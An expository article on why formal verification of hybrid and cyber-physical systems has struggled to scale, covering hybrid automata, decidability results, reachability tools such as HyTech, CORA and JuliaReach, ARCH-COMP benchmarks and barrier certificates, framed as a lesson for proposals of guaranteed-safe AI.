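# Why formal verification of hybrid and cyber-physical systems struggled to scale, and what that suggests for AI safety guarantees

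## What is a hybrid system, and can a computer prove it safe?

A hybrid system is one whose state changes both continuously, as temperature or speed does, and in sudden jumps, as when a controller switches modes. A car engine with microprocessor-controlled fuel injection is an example. A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that senses and controls it. Most cyber-physical systems are hybrid, and people who want to prove things about them usually model them as hybrid systems.

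Formal verification is the attempt to prove, usually with a computer's help, that a design can never do something its designers have ruled out. A proof covers every possible run of the system, including those that nobody would think to test. By about 1990 computer scientists could produce such proofs for some digital circuits and communication protocols, which have a finite (if enormous) number of states. They then began to extend the method to machines that act on the physical world, such as flight controllers, car electronics and medical devices, where an undetected error can kill people.

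Any proof that a hybrid system is safe needs a mathematical model of the system and a precise statement of what must never happen. In the 2020s, some AI researchers proposed using the same two things to build AI systems with guaranteed safety. We can therefore learn about their proposal from how far hybrid system verification got and what stopped it.

### The thermostat

The field's stock example is a thermostat. In the version in Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (1996), the heater is either off or on, and a variable x represents the temperature. When the heater is off, the temperature follows dx/dt = −0.1x, so a room at 20 degrees cools at 2 degrees per unit of time. When the heater is on, the temperature follows dx/dt = 5 − 0.1x, so the same room warms at 3 degrees per unit of time and would settle at 50 degrees if the heater stayed on. The heater is initially off, with the room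 at 20 degrees. It may turn on once the temperature is below 19 and must turn on by 18. It may turn off once the temperature is above 21 and must turn off by 22.

From 20 degrees, the room cools to 19 after about 0.51 time units and to 18 after about 1.05. The heater comes on at some point between those two times, but the model doesn't specify exactly when or assign probabilities to the possible times. If it comes on at 18 degrees, the temperature follows 50 − 32e^(−0.1t) and reaches 22 about 1.34 time units later, when the heater must stop. The temperatures that occur across all possible runs are exactly those from 18 to 22.

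This description is a hybrid automaton, the standard formal model of a hybrid system. It has a finite set of modes (here off and on), each with its own differential equations, and rules for switching between them. A rule can also change a variable's value at the moment of switching. The system may stay in a mode only while that mode's condition holds, which forces the heater on at 18. A state is the current mode together with the current values of all the variables, such as "off, 20 degrees". The state dimension is the number of continuous variables, which is one for the thermostat. A designer who does not know the exact equations can write a range instead, such as "the temperature falls by between 1 and 3 degrees a minute".

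A safety property is a claim that the system never enters a given set of bad states, such as all states below 15 degrees. To check it, one looks for the reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states under permitted inputs and disturbances. If the reachable set and the bad set have no state in common, the system is safe. The thermostat's reachable set is the interval from 18 to 22 degrees in both modes, so the temperature never falls below 15 degrees.

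Some properties cannot be stated without extra variables. One example is the requirement that the heater run for less than two thirds of the first hour. Temperature alone cannot express this, so the modeller has to add a clock for the elapsed time and a second variable that advances only while the heater is on. The problem then has three dimensions instead of one.

A reachability computation starts with the initial states, adds every state the system can reach by one stretch of continuous change or one jump, and repeats until no new states appear. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, compares this with simulation, the usual way of checking a complex design. A simulation follows the system from one starting point under one pattern of disturbances, and there are uncountably many such choices. A reachability computation follows all of them together, one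 time step after another, which takes far more computing than a single simulation but leaves none out.

### What the proof is about

A proof of this kind applies only to the model. In the thermostat, Henzinger wrote the lower limit of 18 degrees into the off mode as an assumption, so the heater comes on in time by definition and nobody has to prove it. The equations leave out faults such as a relay that sticks or a sensor that reads two degrees high, and a real room with either fault could get much colder than 18. A careful modeller can add an extra mode for the stuck relay and an error range for the sensor. The proof then covers those faults too, but the model is larger, and there will always be something the modeller did not think of.

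Models can also behave in ways that no physical device can. Henzinger points out that a hybrid automaton can detect or force an event at one exact real-valued instant. A badly written one can even prevent time from passing some point, for instance by switching infinitely many times in a finite period. This can make a safety proof misleading, since a model in which time stops at noon is trivially safe at one o'clock, even if the real device is not. Checking each component separately does not rule this out, because two automata without the defect can have it once combined.

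Alur (2011), in *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems*, describes a wide gap between a hybrid model and the program that runs on the controller. Programmers bridge it largely by hand, handling task scheduling and interrupts that the model leaves out. The program also computes with finite-precision numbers, while the model uses real numbers. A proof about the model therefore applies to the program only if someone also shows that the program behaves as the model does.

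### Computing too much on purpose

For most systems, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. Verification methods instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this set contains no bad state, the system is safe. A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe model safe, though a sound method may still fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

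Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi work through an example in *HyTech*, their 1997 paper on an early verification program. Their thermostat is quicker than the one above. It keeps the temperature x between 1 and 3 degrees by switching the heater exactly at those limits. The temperature starts at 2 degrees with the heater on. It rises at 5 − x degrees per minute when the heater is on and falls at x degrees per minute when it is off. They wanted to prove that the heater runs for less than 40 of the first 60 minutes.

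HyTech could not handle equations in which the rate of change depends on the temperature itself, so they loosened the model. Between 1 and 3 degrees, the heating rate, 5 − x, lies between 2 and 4, so they let the temperature rise at any rate in that range and, by the same reasoning, fall at any rate from 1 to 3. The loosened model includes every run of the real thermostat, along with many that could never happen. In the worst of these extra runs, the room warms from 1 degree to 3 as slowly as the model permits, which takes a minute, and cools back as fast as it permits, which takes 40 seconds. The heater is then on for three fifths of the time, or 36 minutes of each hour. That is under 40, and HyTech completed the proof after 73 rounds of the computation.

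Using tighter models gives better answers to the same question. The last row follows directly from the thermostat's equations, in which the heater is on for about 0.69 minutes and off for about 1.10 minutes in each cycle.

| Model of the thermostat | Heater-on time in the first hour |
|---|---|
| One range of rates for each mode | at most 36 minutes |
| "On" mode split in two at 2 degrees | at most 33⅓ minutes |
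| Temperature replaced by a clock, with constants rounded to hundredths | at most 23.51 minutes |
| Exact equations | about 23.3 minutes |

If the limit had been 30 minutes instead of 40, the real thermostat would have met it easily, but neither of the looser models would have shown this. The paper also gives an example of a failed check on the loosest model, a run in which the heater is on for 1⅓ of the first 2 minutes. Under the exact equations, the heater is on for about 0.9 minutes, so the run is a false alarm. Somebody has to notice that, refine the model and try again. Refinement usually means splitting modes, which makes the analysis require more computation.

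### What can a computer decide?

Safety is decidable for a class of hybrid automata if there is a program that takes any automaton in the class and any set of bad states, always stops, and correctly determines whether the automaton can reach a bad state. No such program can exist for hybrid automata in general, so their safety is undecidable. Much of the theoretical work of the 1990s went into finding out for which restricted classes safety is decidable.

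The best-known class that does is the timed automaton, whose theory Rajeev Alur and David Dill published in 1994. Every continuous variable is a clock that advances at rate 1, and a switch between modes can only reset a clock or compare it with constants. Kamireddy (2018), in *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis*, gives a lamp as an example. The first press turns the lamp on low and starts a clock. A second press makes the lamp bright if it comes within five seconds and turns it off if it comes later.

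Clocks take infinitely many values, so a computer cannot try them all, but it can group them into a finite number of regions. After rescaling, all the constants in the automaton are whole numbers, and what matters about a set of clocks is the whole part of each reading and the order in which the clocks will reach their next whole number. Readings of 0.3 and 0.7 allow the same future sequences of modes as readings of 0.2 and 0.9, because the second clock reaches 1 first in both cases. Two clocks between 0 and 1 have eleven regions: the four corners of the unit square, its four edges, the diagonal and the two triangles on either side. Differences between readings above the largest constant do not matter, so the number of regions is finite and a computer can search them as it would any finite graph. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size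 of the model, but every known algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, worked out how far this result extends. They start from rectangular automata, in which each variable may change at any rate within a fixed range. In their water tank example, the level falls at between 2 and 4 centimetres a second with the valve in one position and rises at between 1 and 3 with it in the other. Safety remains decidable on two conditions. The automaton must never compare variables that change at different rates, and it must be "initialised", meaning that whenever a switch alters a variable's range of rates, it also gives that variable a new value. The proof replaces each variable with a pair, one following its lowest possible value and the other its highest, and converts the result into a timed automaton.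 An automaton with n variables becomes one with 2n + 1, and the problem stays PSPACE-complete.

Physical quantities tend to violate initialisation. The water level in a tank, for example, does not jump to a new value when somebody turns the valve. A system can still meet the condition if it switches only at known values, because "resetting" a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Henzinger describes a railway gate that opens and closes at 9 degrees per second. If the gate always completes its movement, it is at exactly 0 or 90 degrees whenever it starts to move, so it fits the decidable class. It no longer fits if a second train can make it reverse partway, at whatever angle it has reached.

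Adding one stopwatch to a timed automaton is enough to make the problem undecidable. A stopwatch is a variable that either advances at rate 1 or stops and keeps its value, like the extra variable that measured the heater's running time. Čerāns had shown in 1992 that three stopwatches make the problem undecidable, but the case of one had remained open.

The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two whole-number counters that they can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. Given a suitable encoding, such a machine can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually halts. Henzinger and colleagues show how to build, for any two-counter machine, an automaton that can reach a certain mode exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such automata would also decide whether any two-counter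 machine halts, so no such algorithm exists.

The ingenious part is how a clock that never goes above 4 can hold a counter of any size. It stores the number as a fraction. A counter that stands at u becomes a clock reading of 2^(1−u), so zero is 2, one is 1, two is ½, three is ¼. Adding one to the counter means halving the reading, and subtracting one means doubling it. The stopwatch is there to do the doubling:

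- Each clock restarts on reaching 4, so after a round of four time units it is back where it was. Say clock c reads x at the start of a round.
- The stopwatch restarts from zero at the moment c does. Exactly x time units of the round remain, so at the end of it the stopwatch also reads x.
- In the next round the stopwatch stands still until c gets to 4, then runs for the x time units that are left. It now reads 2x, and the automaton copies this back into c by the same trick.

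To halve a reading, the automaton sets a spare clock to an arbitrary value, doubles that value, and continues only if the result equals c.

The theorem does not seem to depend on infinite precision, even though a counter at 50 needs a clock reading of 2^(−49), which no instrument could measure. Henzinger mentions a version of the theory that replaces single, infinitely precise runs with bundles of nearly identical ones, and reports that its results do not differ significantly. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every automaton in the class, but a particular aircraft controller may still have a short proof of safety.

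The boundary between decidable and undecidable hybrid systems is also less sharp than it first looked. In the conference paper *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) claimed to have found "the precise boundary", but the 1998 journal version has "a boundary". The later wording is safer because they had shown only that their own conditions cannot be relaxed without losing decidability. Quite different classes of systems could also be decidable.

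### What this meant for the tools

Safety is undecidable for almost every hybrid system that a control engineer would care about, so people who built verification tools had to give something up. They could approximate and accept false alarms, or run the exact procedure without knowing whether it would finish. They could also check only a fixed stretch of time, as Maler does for most of his tutorial, because the computation may never finish without a time limit. Some researchers later avoided computing reachable sets and instead searched for a barrier certificate, a function whose zero level separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and is a boundary that no trajectory can cross.

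According to Alur, HyTech, from the mid-1990s, was the first model checker to carry out this reachability analysis for hybrid systems. It worked on what its developers called linear hybrid automata. In control theory, dx/dt = −0.1x is a linear system, but it is not linear in HyTech's sense because the rate depends on x. HyTech allowed rates to vary only within linear limits fixed by the mode. Under that restriction, the states the system can reach in one step always form a union of polyhedra, shapes with flat faces in as many dimensions as there are variables, and HyTech could compute them exactly. Frehse, Giacobbe and Zaffanella note that safety is undecidable for these automata, even though the states reachable along any given finite path can be computed exactly. Given enough time and memory, HyTech would find a bad state if one was reachable, but otherwise it might keep adding polyhedra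 forever. The thermostat proof avoided this by covering only 60 minutes of the system's operation.

Besides answering yes or no, HyTech could calculate values that an engineer could use in a design. In one example a train approaches a level crossing at up to 50 metres per time unit, and the gate must be shut whenever the train is within 10 metres. The controller shuts the gate after 5 units on a clock that may run 10 per cent slow, so the delay can reach 5.56 units of real time. HyTech calculated that a sensor must report the train at a distance of 287 and 7/9 metres, which is the 277.8 metres that the train can cover in that time plus the 10. The sensor in the original design stood at 1,000 metres. HyTech's developers also tried the tool on an audio protocol from Philips and a steam boiler, and other researchers used it on an aircraft's landing gear.

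In the HyTech paper, Henzinger and colleagues recommended specialised timed-automata tools such as Uppaal, instead of HyTech, for systems that were mostly clocks. For systems whose difficulty lay mainly in the continuous part, they recommended numerical methods, because approximating the dynamics with constant ranges of rates was likely to be too crude. Three years later, two of them and new co-authors wrote in *Beyond HyTech* (Henzinger, Horowitz and colleagues, 2000) that HyTech "severely restricts the continuous dynamics" and often forced its users into "prohibitively expensive" approximations. Their replacement, HyperTech, worked directly on general differential equations by enclosing the true solution in numerical intervals. They tried it on a thermostat with a delay, a pair of water tanks and a collision-avoidance protocol for aircraft.

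Undecidability limited these tools less in practice than the amount of computation they required. The HyTech paper calls the question of whether the computation must eventually stop more theoretical than practical, since a run that has used up all the available memory is of little use even if it would have finished on a larger machine. The polyhedra that made HyTech exact require a lot of computation, and Alur notes that the amount grows exponentially with the number of variables, of which the thermostat needed three.

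## How do reachability tools work, and where does the computation become too large?

Most reachability tools since HyTech work directly on the differential equations, usually by carrying a set of states forward in short time steps. They can now handle thousands of variables when the system is linear, meaning that each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables and inputs. Most of the nonlinear and hybrid systems in the tools' yearly competition have between two and about fifty variables.

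### One step of the computation

Suppose a weight on a spring has position x and velocity y, in units that make the equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. If nothing disturbs the weight, its state moves clockwise around a circle in the x-y plane at one radian per unit of time. Multiplying the current state by the matrix exponential e^(Aδ), where A holds the coefficients of the differential equations, gives the state a short time δ later. For the spring, this matrix is a rotation. The matrix is the same for every starting state, so a computer can apply it to a whole set of states at once.

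Althoff (2017), in *Reachability Analysis of Large Linear Systems with Uncertain Inputs*, describes how to get from there to a set that covers every moment of the interval:

1. Multiply the starting set by the matrix exponential. This gives the states that the system can be in after time δ if there are no disturbances.
2. Take the convex hull of the two sets, which is the smallest convex shape that contains both. It would cover everything in between if the system moved in straight lines.
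3. Enlarge the hull twice, once to allow for the curvature of the real trajectories and once for everything that uncertain inputs could have added.

The program then does the same for the next interval, and the next. The resulting chain of sets is a flowpipe.

The allowance for curvature shrinks quickly as the steps get shorter. On a circle of radius 1, an arc of 45 degrees bulges 0.076 beyond the straight line between its ends, and an arc of 4.5 degrees only 0.0008. Whether shorter steps always give a better answer depends on how the computer stores the sets.

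### The wrapping effect

The simplest way to store a set is as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Maler notes that shifting or stretching a box produces another box, but rotating it generally does not. A tool that stores only boxes therefore has to enclose the rotated box in a larger one at every step.

Suppose the spring's starting states fill a square that extends 1 unit from the origin in each direction. After an eighth of a turn, the square stands on one corner, and the smallest upright box around it extends √2 (about 1.41) units in each direction. The tool starts the next step from this whole box, including four corner regions that contain no reachable states. After eight steps, the weight is back where it began and the true set is the original square again, but the computed box extends 16 units in each direction and has 256 times the area.

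Shorter steps make this worse, because the tool draws more boxes:

| Rotation in each step | Size of the box after one full turn (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 45 degrees | 16 |
| 10 degrees | 199 |
| 1 degree | 480 |

This is the wrapping effect, which *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) defines as the amplification of over-approximation errors over successive steps. The spring's motion is easy to predict, and the error comes entirely from the shape the tool uses to store its intermediate results.

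General polytopes (bounded polyhedra) do not have this problem, since a program can rotate one exactly by rotating its corners. But a box in 20 dimensions has about a million corners, and one in 100 dimensions has about 10^30. Ellipsoids take little memory to store and rotate exactly, but the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so adding the disturbances at each step requires another approximation.

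### Zonotopes and support functions

Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, used zonotopes, which suit both operations. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p, called generators. It contains every point c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p with each β between −1 and 1. The square above has its centre at the origin and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). A program can rotate the square exactly by rotating these two vectors. To add two zonotopes, it adds their centres and joins their lists of generators. A box in 100 dimensions needs only 100 generators. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, computed reachable sets in up to 100 dimensions within a few seconds.

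The lists still grow because every step adds the generators of a new disturbance set. To keep them short, tools replace the least important generators with a box. If the next step rotates that box, some of the wrapping effect returns.

*Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs* (Le Guernic, Girard and Maler, 2006) presented an algorithm that avoids this. Let Φ be the matrix that advances the system by one step, X the starting set and U the set of disturbances that one step can add. After k steps, the reachable set is the sum of ΦᵏX, U, ΦU, Φ²U and so on up to Φᵏ⁻¹U. The obvious method multiplies the whole total by Φ at each step, then adds the newest disturbance. The 2006 algorithm multiplies only the X term and the latest disturbance term, whose descriptions never get longer, and adds each new disturbance term to a running total that it never multiplies.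 It may simplify the running total to save memory, but later multiplications by Φ don't magnify the resulting error.

In the spring example, suppose each 45-degree step adds a disturbance of up to 0.01 in each direction. After a full turn, the computed set extends 16.36 units with boxes and the obvious method, but 1.10 units with the separate running total, even if the tool stores that total as a plain box.

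Support functions do something similar without storing a shape. *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (Gurung, Deka and colleagues, 2016) defines the support function of a set as a function that takes a direction and returns the set's greatest extent in that direction. To measure a rotated set, a program measures the original set in a direction rotated the other way. To measure a sum of two sets, it adds their extents in the same direction. A single direction is enough to check whether the spring ever stretches past 5 units. To approximate the whole shape, a user can choose several dozen directions and get a polytope that encloses the set.

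A series of tools implemented these ideas. PHAVer, which Goran Frehse published in 2005, still used polyhedra, as HyTech had. SpaceEx, from 2011, relied mainly on support functions. Flow*, from 2013, was built for nonlinear systems, and in 2015 Althoff introduced CORA, which uses mostly zonotopes. JuliaReach, which was competing against them by 2018, offers several kinds of set.

### Linear systems with thousands of variables

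For large linear systems, the main obstacle is the matrix exponential. The matrix A is usually mostly zeros, because each part of a physical system interacts with only a few neighbours, but its exponential has almost no zeros. With a million variables, the exponential has 10^12 entries, which take up about 8 terabytes. According to Althoff, even the most efficient algorithms became too slow for practical use beyond about 1,000 variables if the inputs could vary over time.

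Althoff handled larger systems by never computing the full matrix e^(At). For a given vector v, one can closely approximate e^(At)v with a combination of v, Av, A²v and a limited number of further terms, which span a Krylov subspace. Althoff also bounded the error of this approximation, so the result is still an over-approximation of the reachable set. He used this method to compute reachable sets for systems with several thousand variables, including a model of a bridge under arbitrarily varying disturbances.

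*Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) reached that scale by using two more features of the problem. The starting states often vary in only a few ways, even when there are many variables, and the definition of the bad states often involves only a few quantities. If the starting set has i independent dimensions and the safety property depends on o quantities, the program needs only an o-by-i projection of the matrix exponential at each time step. It can compute this from ordinary simulations, and the number required is the smaller of i and o.

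The billion-variable system models heat spreading through a solid block, with one variable for each point of a three-dimensional mesh. In the version that researchers now use as a benchmark, a region at one end of the block starts at a single uncertain temperature, and the task is to find how hot the centre gets. Although the physics involves an enormous number of variables, only the starting temperature is uncertain and only the centre's temperature has to be tracked.

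The result also guarantees less than the proofs described so far. Bak and colleagues check the system only at separate instants, use ordinary floating-point arithmetic without tracking rounding errors, and allow no varying inputs. One of their own examples shows why checking only at separate instants matters. A spring starts at x = −5 with a velocity between 0 and 1, and the bad states are those with x = 4, an unusually thin set. They check it every π/4 time units and find a violation at 3π/4. Had they checked only every π/2, they would have found x at −5, then between 0 and 1, then at 5, and declared the system safe, although every run passes through 4. Some methods enlarge the computed sets to cover the time between checks, but this takes more computation.

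ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2017, gives a fairer picture of what tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for linear systems, where two tools, CORA and JuliaReach, attempted eight benchmarks. One was the heat problem, in sizes from 125 variables to a million. CORA solved the 125,000-variable version in 1,193 seconds, while JuliaReach took 3,180 seconds and checked only separate instants. Neither tool solved the million-variable version.

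Developers normally tune their tools by hand for each problem, choosing settings such as the step length and the number of generators to keep. The 2026 competition therefore included randomly generated linear systems that the developers had not seen. CORA solved each of them, up to 5,000 variables, in under a minute. JuliaReach gave no result for those with 500 variables or more. For linear systems without switching, the number of variables is no longer a serious limit for at least one tool, even without tuning by an expert.

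### Nonlinear dynamics

When the equations are nonlinear, no single matrix advances every state. Tools commonly replace the equations with a linear approximation around the middle of the current set and treat the approximation error as an extra disturbance. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Immler, Althoff and colleagues, 2019) describes CORA repeating this for each time interval.

Suppose a variable x changes at the rate x², and the current set runs from c − r to c + r. The rate equals c² + 2c(x − c) + (x − c)². A tool keeps the first two terms, which are linear in x, and replaces the last with a disturbance between 0 and r². The disturbance is at most 0.01 when r is 0.1 and at most 1 when r is 1, so making the set ten times as wide makes the error a hundred times as large. This error then widens the next set. Past a certain width, the computed sets grow without bound, even if all the real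 trajectories stay close together.

Taylor models reduce the error by keeping more terms. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in time and the unknown starting values, plus a small interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. It can therefore represent nonconvex sets. For example, it can exactly represent the curve of points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1, while any convex set containing the curve must also include points outside it. Flow* and JuliaReach use Taylor models for nonlinear systems.

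The number of terms grows quickly with the number of variables. A general polynomial of degree 5 has 3,003 coefficients in 10 variables and about 97 million in 100 variables. The model uses one such polynomial for each variable of the system, so tools keep the degree low. In every nonlinear benchmark that JuliaReach solved in 2026, its developers used terms of higher degree in time but only of degree 1 in the starting values.

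Even a system with few variables can be expensive. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include a chemical reaction with only three concentrations, in which some processes are vastly faster than others. The fast ones force a tool to take tiny steps throughout. In the hardest version, JuliaReach took 320,181 steps and 217 seconds to cover 40 seconds of the reaction, and a tool called DynIbex needed 6,432 seconds. (KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, settled the same benchmark in 0.2 seconds without computing reachable states.)

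### Switching conditions

A flowpipe usually overlaps a switching condition for a stretch of time. The first thermostat in the previous section may turn its heater on at any moment between about 0.51 and 1.05 time units. With time steps of 0.01, about 54 of the flowpipe's sets overlap the switching condition, and each could start a new flowpipe with the heater on. If each new flowpipe led to 50 more at the next switch, there would be over 2,500 after two switches and over 125,000 after three.

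The alternative is to merge the overlapping sets into one. This adds no error for the thermostat, since overlapping temperature intervals combine into a single interval. In several dimensions, a simple shape drawn around many sets includes states that none of them contained, and the error grows in the next mode. Before merging, the tool also has to compute which part of each set satisfies the condition. Cutting a zonotope with a plane does not generally leave a zonotope, so the tool has to approximate again or change to another representation.

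Gurung and colleagues ran SpaceEx on a standard problem in which an object crosses a plane divided into 25 square cells, each with its own dynamics. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. Exploring five levels of switches took 215 seconds and exploring seven took 1,232.

How long this takes depends largely on how uncertain the switching time is. One linear benchmark from 2026 models an electric brake whose controller acts 1,001 times, always at known instants. JuliaReach handled it in 0.1 seconds, using an algorithm designed for such switches. In another benchmark, a spacecraft approaches a target and may have to abort, after which it drifts without thrust and must not hit the target. CORA took 11 seconds when the abort came at exactly 120 minutes, but 239 seconds when it could come at any time in the first 240 minutes. JuliaReach took about 1 second on the first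 version but gave no result for the second.

In the 2019 competition, the nonlinear version of the spacecraft problem had the abort at exactly 120 minutes, and a tool called Ariadne verified it in 172 seconds. By 2026 the organisers had changed the abort to any time between 120 and 150 minutes and made the starting velocity uncertain. CORA finished this version in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141, but Ariadne did not finish. Geretti and colleagues explain that the loose switching condition produced too many separate trajectories and that Ariadne had no way to recombine them. They add that the region where the switch happens is geometrically very simple.

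*The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, a review by the organisers Abate, Althoff and colleagues, gives this as the reason hybrid benchmarks are so much smaller than purely continuous ones. The largest hybrid system in the 2026 linear category is a vehicle powertrain with 51 continuous variables, and its possible starting states all lie on one line segment.

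### Large starting sets

Nonlinear dynamics are harder to verify from a wide starting set because the linearisation error grows faster than the set. The usual remedy is to split the set and verify each piece separately. Halving the set along every dimension produces 2 pieces for one variable, 128 for seven and about a million for 20.

The competition measures this effect with a seven-variable model of enzyme activity. Each variable starts within some distance W of a central value, and the tools must show that one concentration stays below a limit for 20 time units. In 2026 DynIbex took 12 seconds for W = 0.01 and 29 seconds for W = 0.05. For W = 0.1 its developers had to cut the starting set into 64 pieces, and the run took 1,820 seconds. JuliaReach took about a second in all three cases, so the difficulty depends a good deal on the method.

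Another benchmark from the same year models two coupled oscillators with an uncertain coupling strength, using five variables. To limit the error, CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and placed two artificial switching surfaces in the flowpipe's path by hand. Otherwise, Geretti and colleagues write, the computed set "would explode in size". Someone has to know where to put these surfaces, and a new system generally needs a new arrangement.

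### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control theorists have developed a different method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works backwards from the bad states. The user chooses a function that is negative on the bad states and positive elsewhere. For each starting state, the method calculates the lowest value this function will reach under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. These values satisfy a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which a computer solves on a grid covering the whole state space. If the value for a state is negative, no controller can guarantee safety from that state.

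Solving for reachable sets on a grid avoids much of what makes flowpipes difficult. Nonlinear equations and irregular sets need no special treatment, there is no starting set to split, and the solution also shows which control action is best in each state. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each axis, it has 10^4 points in two dimensions, 10^8 in four and 10^12 in six. At 8 bytes per point, the four-dimensional grid takes 800 megabytes for each instant of time, which a laptop can hold, while the six-dimensional grid takes 8 terabytes.

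The standard model of a small drone has 12 variables for position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so the grid would have 10^24 cells. In the 2019 competition, six flowpipe tools verified such a drone in 2 to 108 seconds. But they checked only one fixed controller over a five-second flight, with starting positions and velocities within 0.4 of zero, whereas the grid method covers every starting state and every possible controller at once. The grid method's numerical solution approaches the true one as the grid becomes finer, but on any particular grid it may err in either direction, so it is not sound unless somebody bounds the error separately.

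### What has changed since the first competitions

The 2026 nonlinear category had six tools and seven benchmarks. Two of the tools, KeYmaera X and PRoTECT, search for other kinds of proof instead of computing flowpipes.

In one benchmark, tools check whether a self-driving car that follows a planned path will avoid other vehicles and the edge of the road, given errors in its sensors and steering. The model has ten variables, five for the car and five for the path. For a single planned manoeuvre, JuliaReach took 32 seconds, CORA 152 and DynIbex 573, and the other three tools gave no result. JuliaReach solved an easier problem, because it cannot represent disturbances that vary over time and treated them as unknown constants.

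The largest nonlinear benchmark is a power grid, the IEEE 14-bus system, which engineers have long used as a small test case. A bus is a point where generators, loads and lines connect. One generator loses power for 0.03 seconds, and the tools must show that the network then returns to normal. The model has 15 variables governed by differential equations and another 27 linked to them by algebraic equations. Only CORA solved it, in 299 seconds. Its developers used their knowledge of power systems to divide the network into two parts, which they analysed separately to estimate the linearisation error. DynIbex covered only half a second of the required five, even with reduced noise.

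The enzyme model has the same equations, starting sets and limits as in the 2019 competition, so the results are directly comparable. These are the results for the largest starting set. The final width is the range of the critical concentration at the end of the run, so a smaller width means a more accurate result.

| Tool | 2019: time | 2019: final width | 2026: time | 2026: final width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
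| Ariadne | 1,317 s | 1.96 | 299 s | 0.21 |
| CORA | 56 s | 0.11 | 248 s | 0.060 |
| DynIbex | no result | no result | 1,820 s | 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 3.4 s | 0.05 | 0.9 s | 0.031 |

The 2019 times come from the developers' own computers, so small differences in speed mean little. Accuracy has clearly improved. CORA is slower than it was, but its settings for this problem are now automatic, whereas its developers previously chose them by hand.

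The size of the systems has changed much less. The largest nonlinear model in 2019 was the drone, with 12 variables, and the largest in 2026 was the power grid, with 15 variables and another 27 that depend on them. These sizes are not a firm limit, since the organisers prefer problems that most of the tools can attempt, and Abate and colleagues say the nonlinear category has not particularly emphasised adding variables. But DynIbex's developers blamed the power grid's high dimension for their tool's very long computation times, and KeYmaera X's developers also said dimension was their difficulty with that model.

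Abate and colleagues estimate that the size of system that tools can handle in the linear category has grown by several orders of magnitude since 2017. Almost all of that growth was in systems that never switch modes. The early competitions included a building model with 48 variables, which the organisers later removed in favour of harder problems. Seven tools entered the category in 2017, but only CORA and JuliaReach did in 2026.

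## What do barrier certificates and theorem provers achieve without computing reachable states?

To prove a system safe without computing its reachable set, it is enough to find a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that no trajectory can leave. Such a region is an invariant. The reachable set is the smallest invariant that contains the starting states, but a larger one with a simpler description works as well if it also excludes the unsafe states.

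Checking a proposed invariant requires only the differential equations, not their solutions. The check has no time steps over which error could build up, and its conclusion holds for all time. The hard part is finding the invariant. Some tools search for one by numerical optimisation, and theorem provers combine such searches with logical rules.

### Barrier certificates

Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, describe the invariant with a single function B of the state, which must meet three conditions:

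- B is at most 0 at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B never increases along a trajectory, whatever the disturbances do.

Every run starts with B at or below zero, and B cannot rise, so no run ever reaches an unsafe state.

Adding friction to the weight on a spring from the previous section gives dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − y. The weight starts anywhere within 0.5 of the origin in the x-y plane, and states with x ≥ 2 are unsafe. Let B = x² + y² − 1. At the starting states, x² + y² is at most 0.25, so B is at most −0.75. Where x is 2 or more, B is at least 3. Along a trajectory, B changes at the rate 2xy + 2y(−x − y), which simplifies to −2y² and is never positive. B therefore never rises above −0.75, so the weight never reaches x = 2.

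The same B works for the system without friction, where its rate of change is exactly zero. On that system, a tool that stored boxes computed a set 16 times too wide after one turn. If the friction is ky instead of y, B changes at the rate −2ky², so the same certificate works for every friction coefficient k ≥ 0.

No linear choice of B proves this system safe, because ax + by + c changes at the rate (a − b)y − bx, which is positive somewhere unless a and b are both zero.

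One of Prajna and Jadbabaie's examples adds a cubic term to the same oscillator, with a coefficient known only to within 10 per cent. This term creates an unstable equilibrium at x = √3, inside the starting set, so some runs stay near it for arbitrarily long before they move away. A reachability computation over a fixed time span cannot settle what those runs eventually do, but a barrier certificate of degree 4 does.

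For a hybrid system, Prajna and Jadbabaie use one function per mode. Each function has to meet the conditions only in the states its mode allows. If the old mode's function is at most 0 before a switch, the new mode's function must also be at most 0 after it. They tried this on a system with three variables and a controller that switches on when one of them grows too large. Their first certificate proved the system safe for disturbances of up to 0.005. By alternately adjusting the certificate and the auxiliary terms in its proof, they raised this limit to 0.625 and then to their target of 1.

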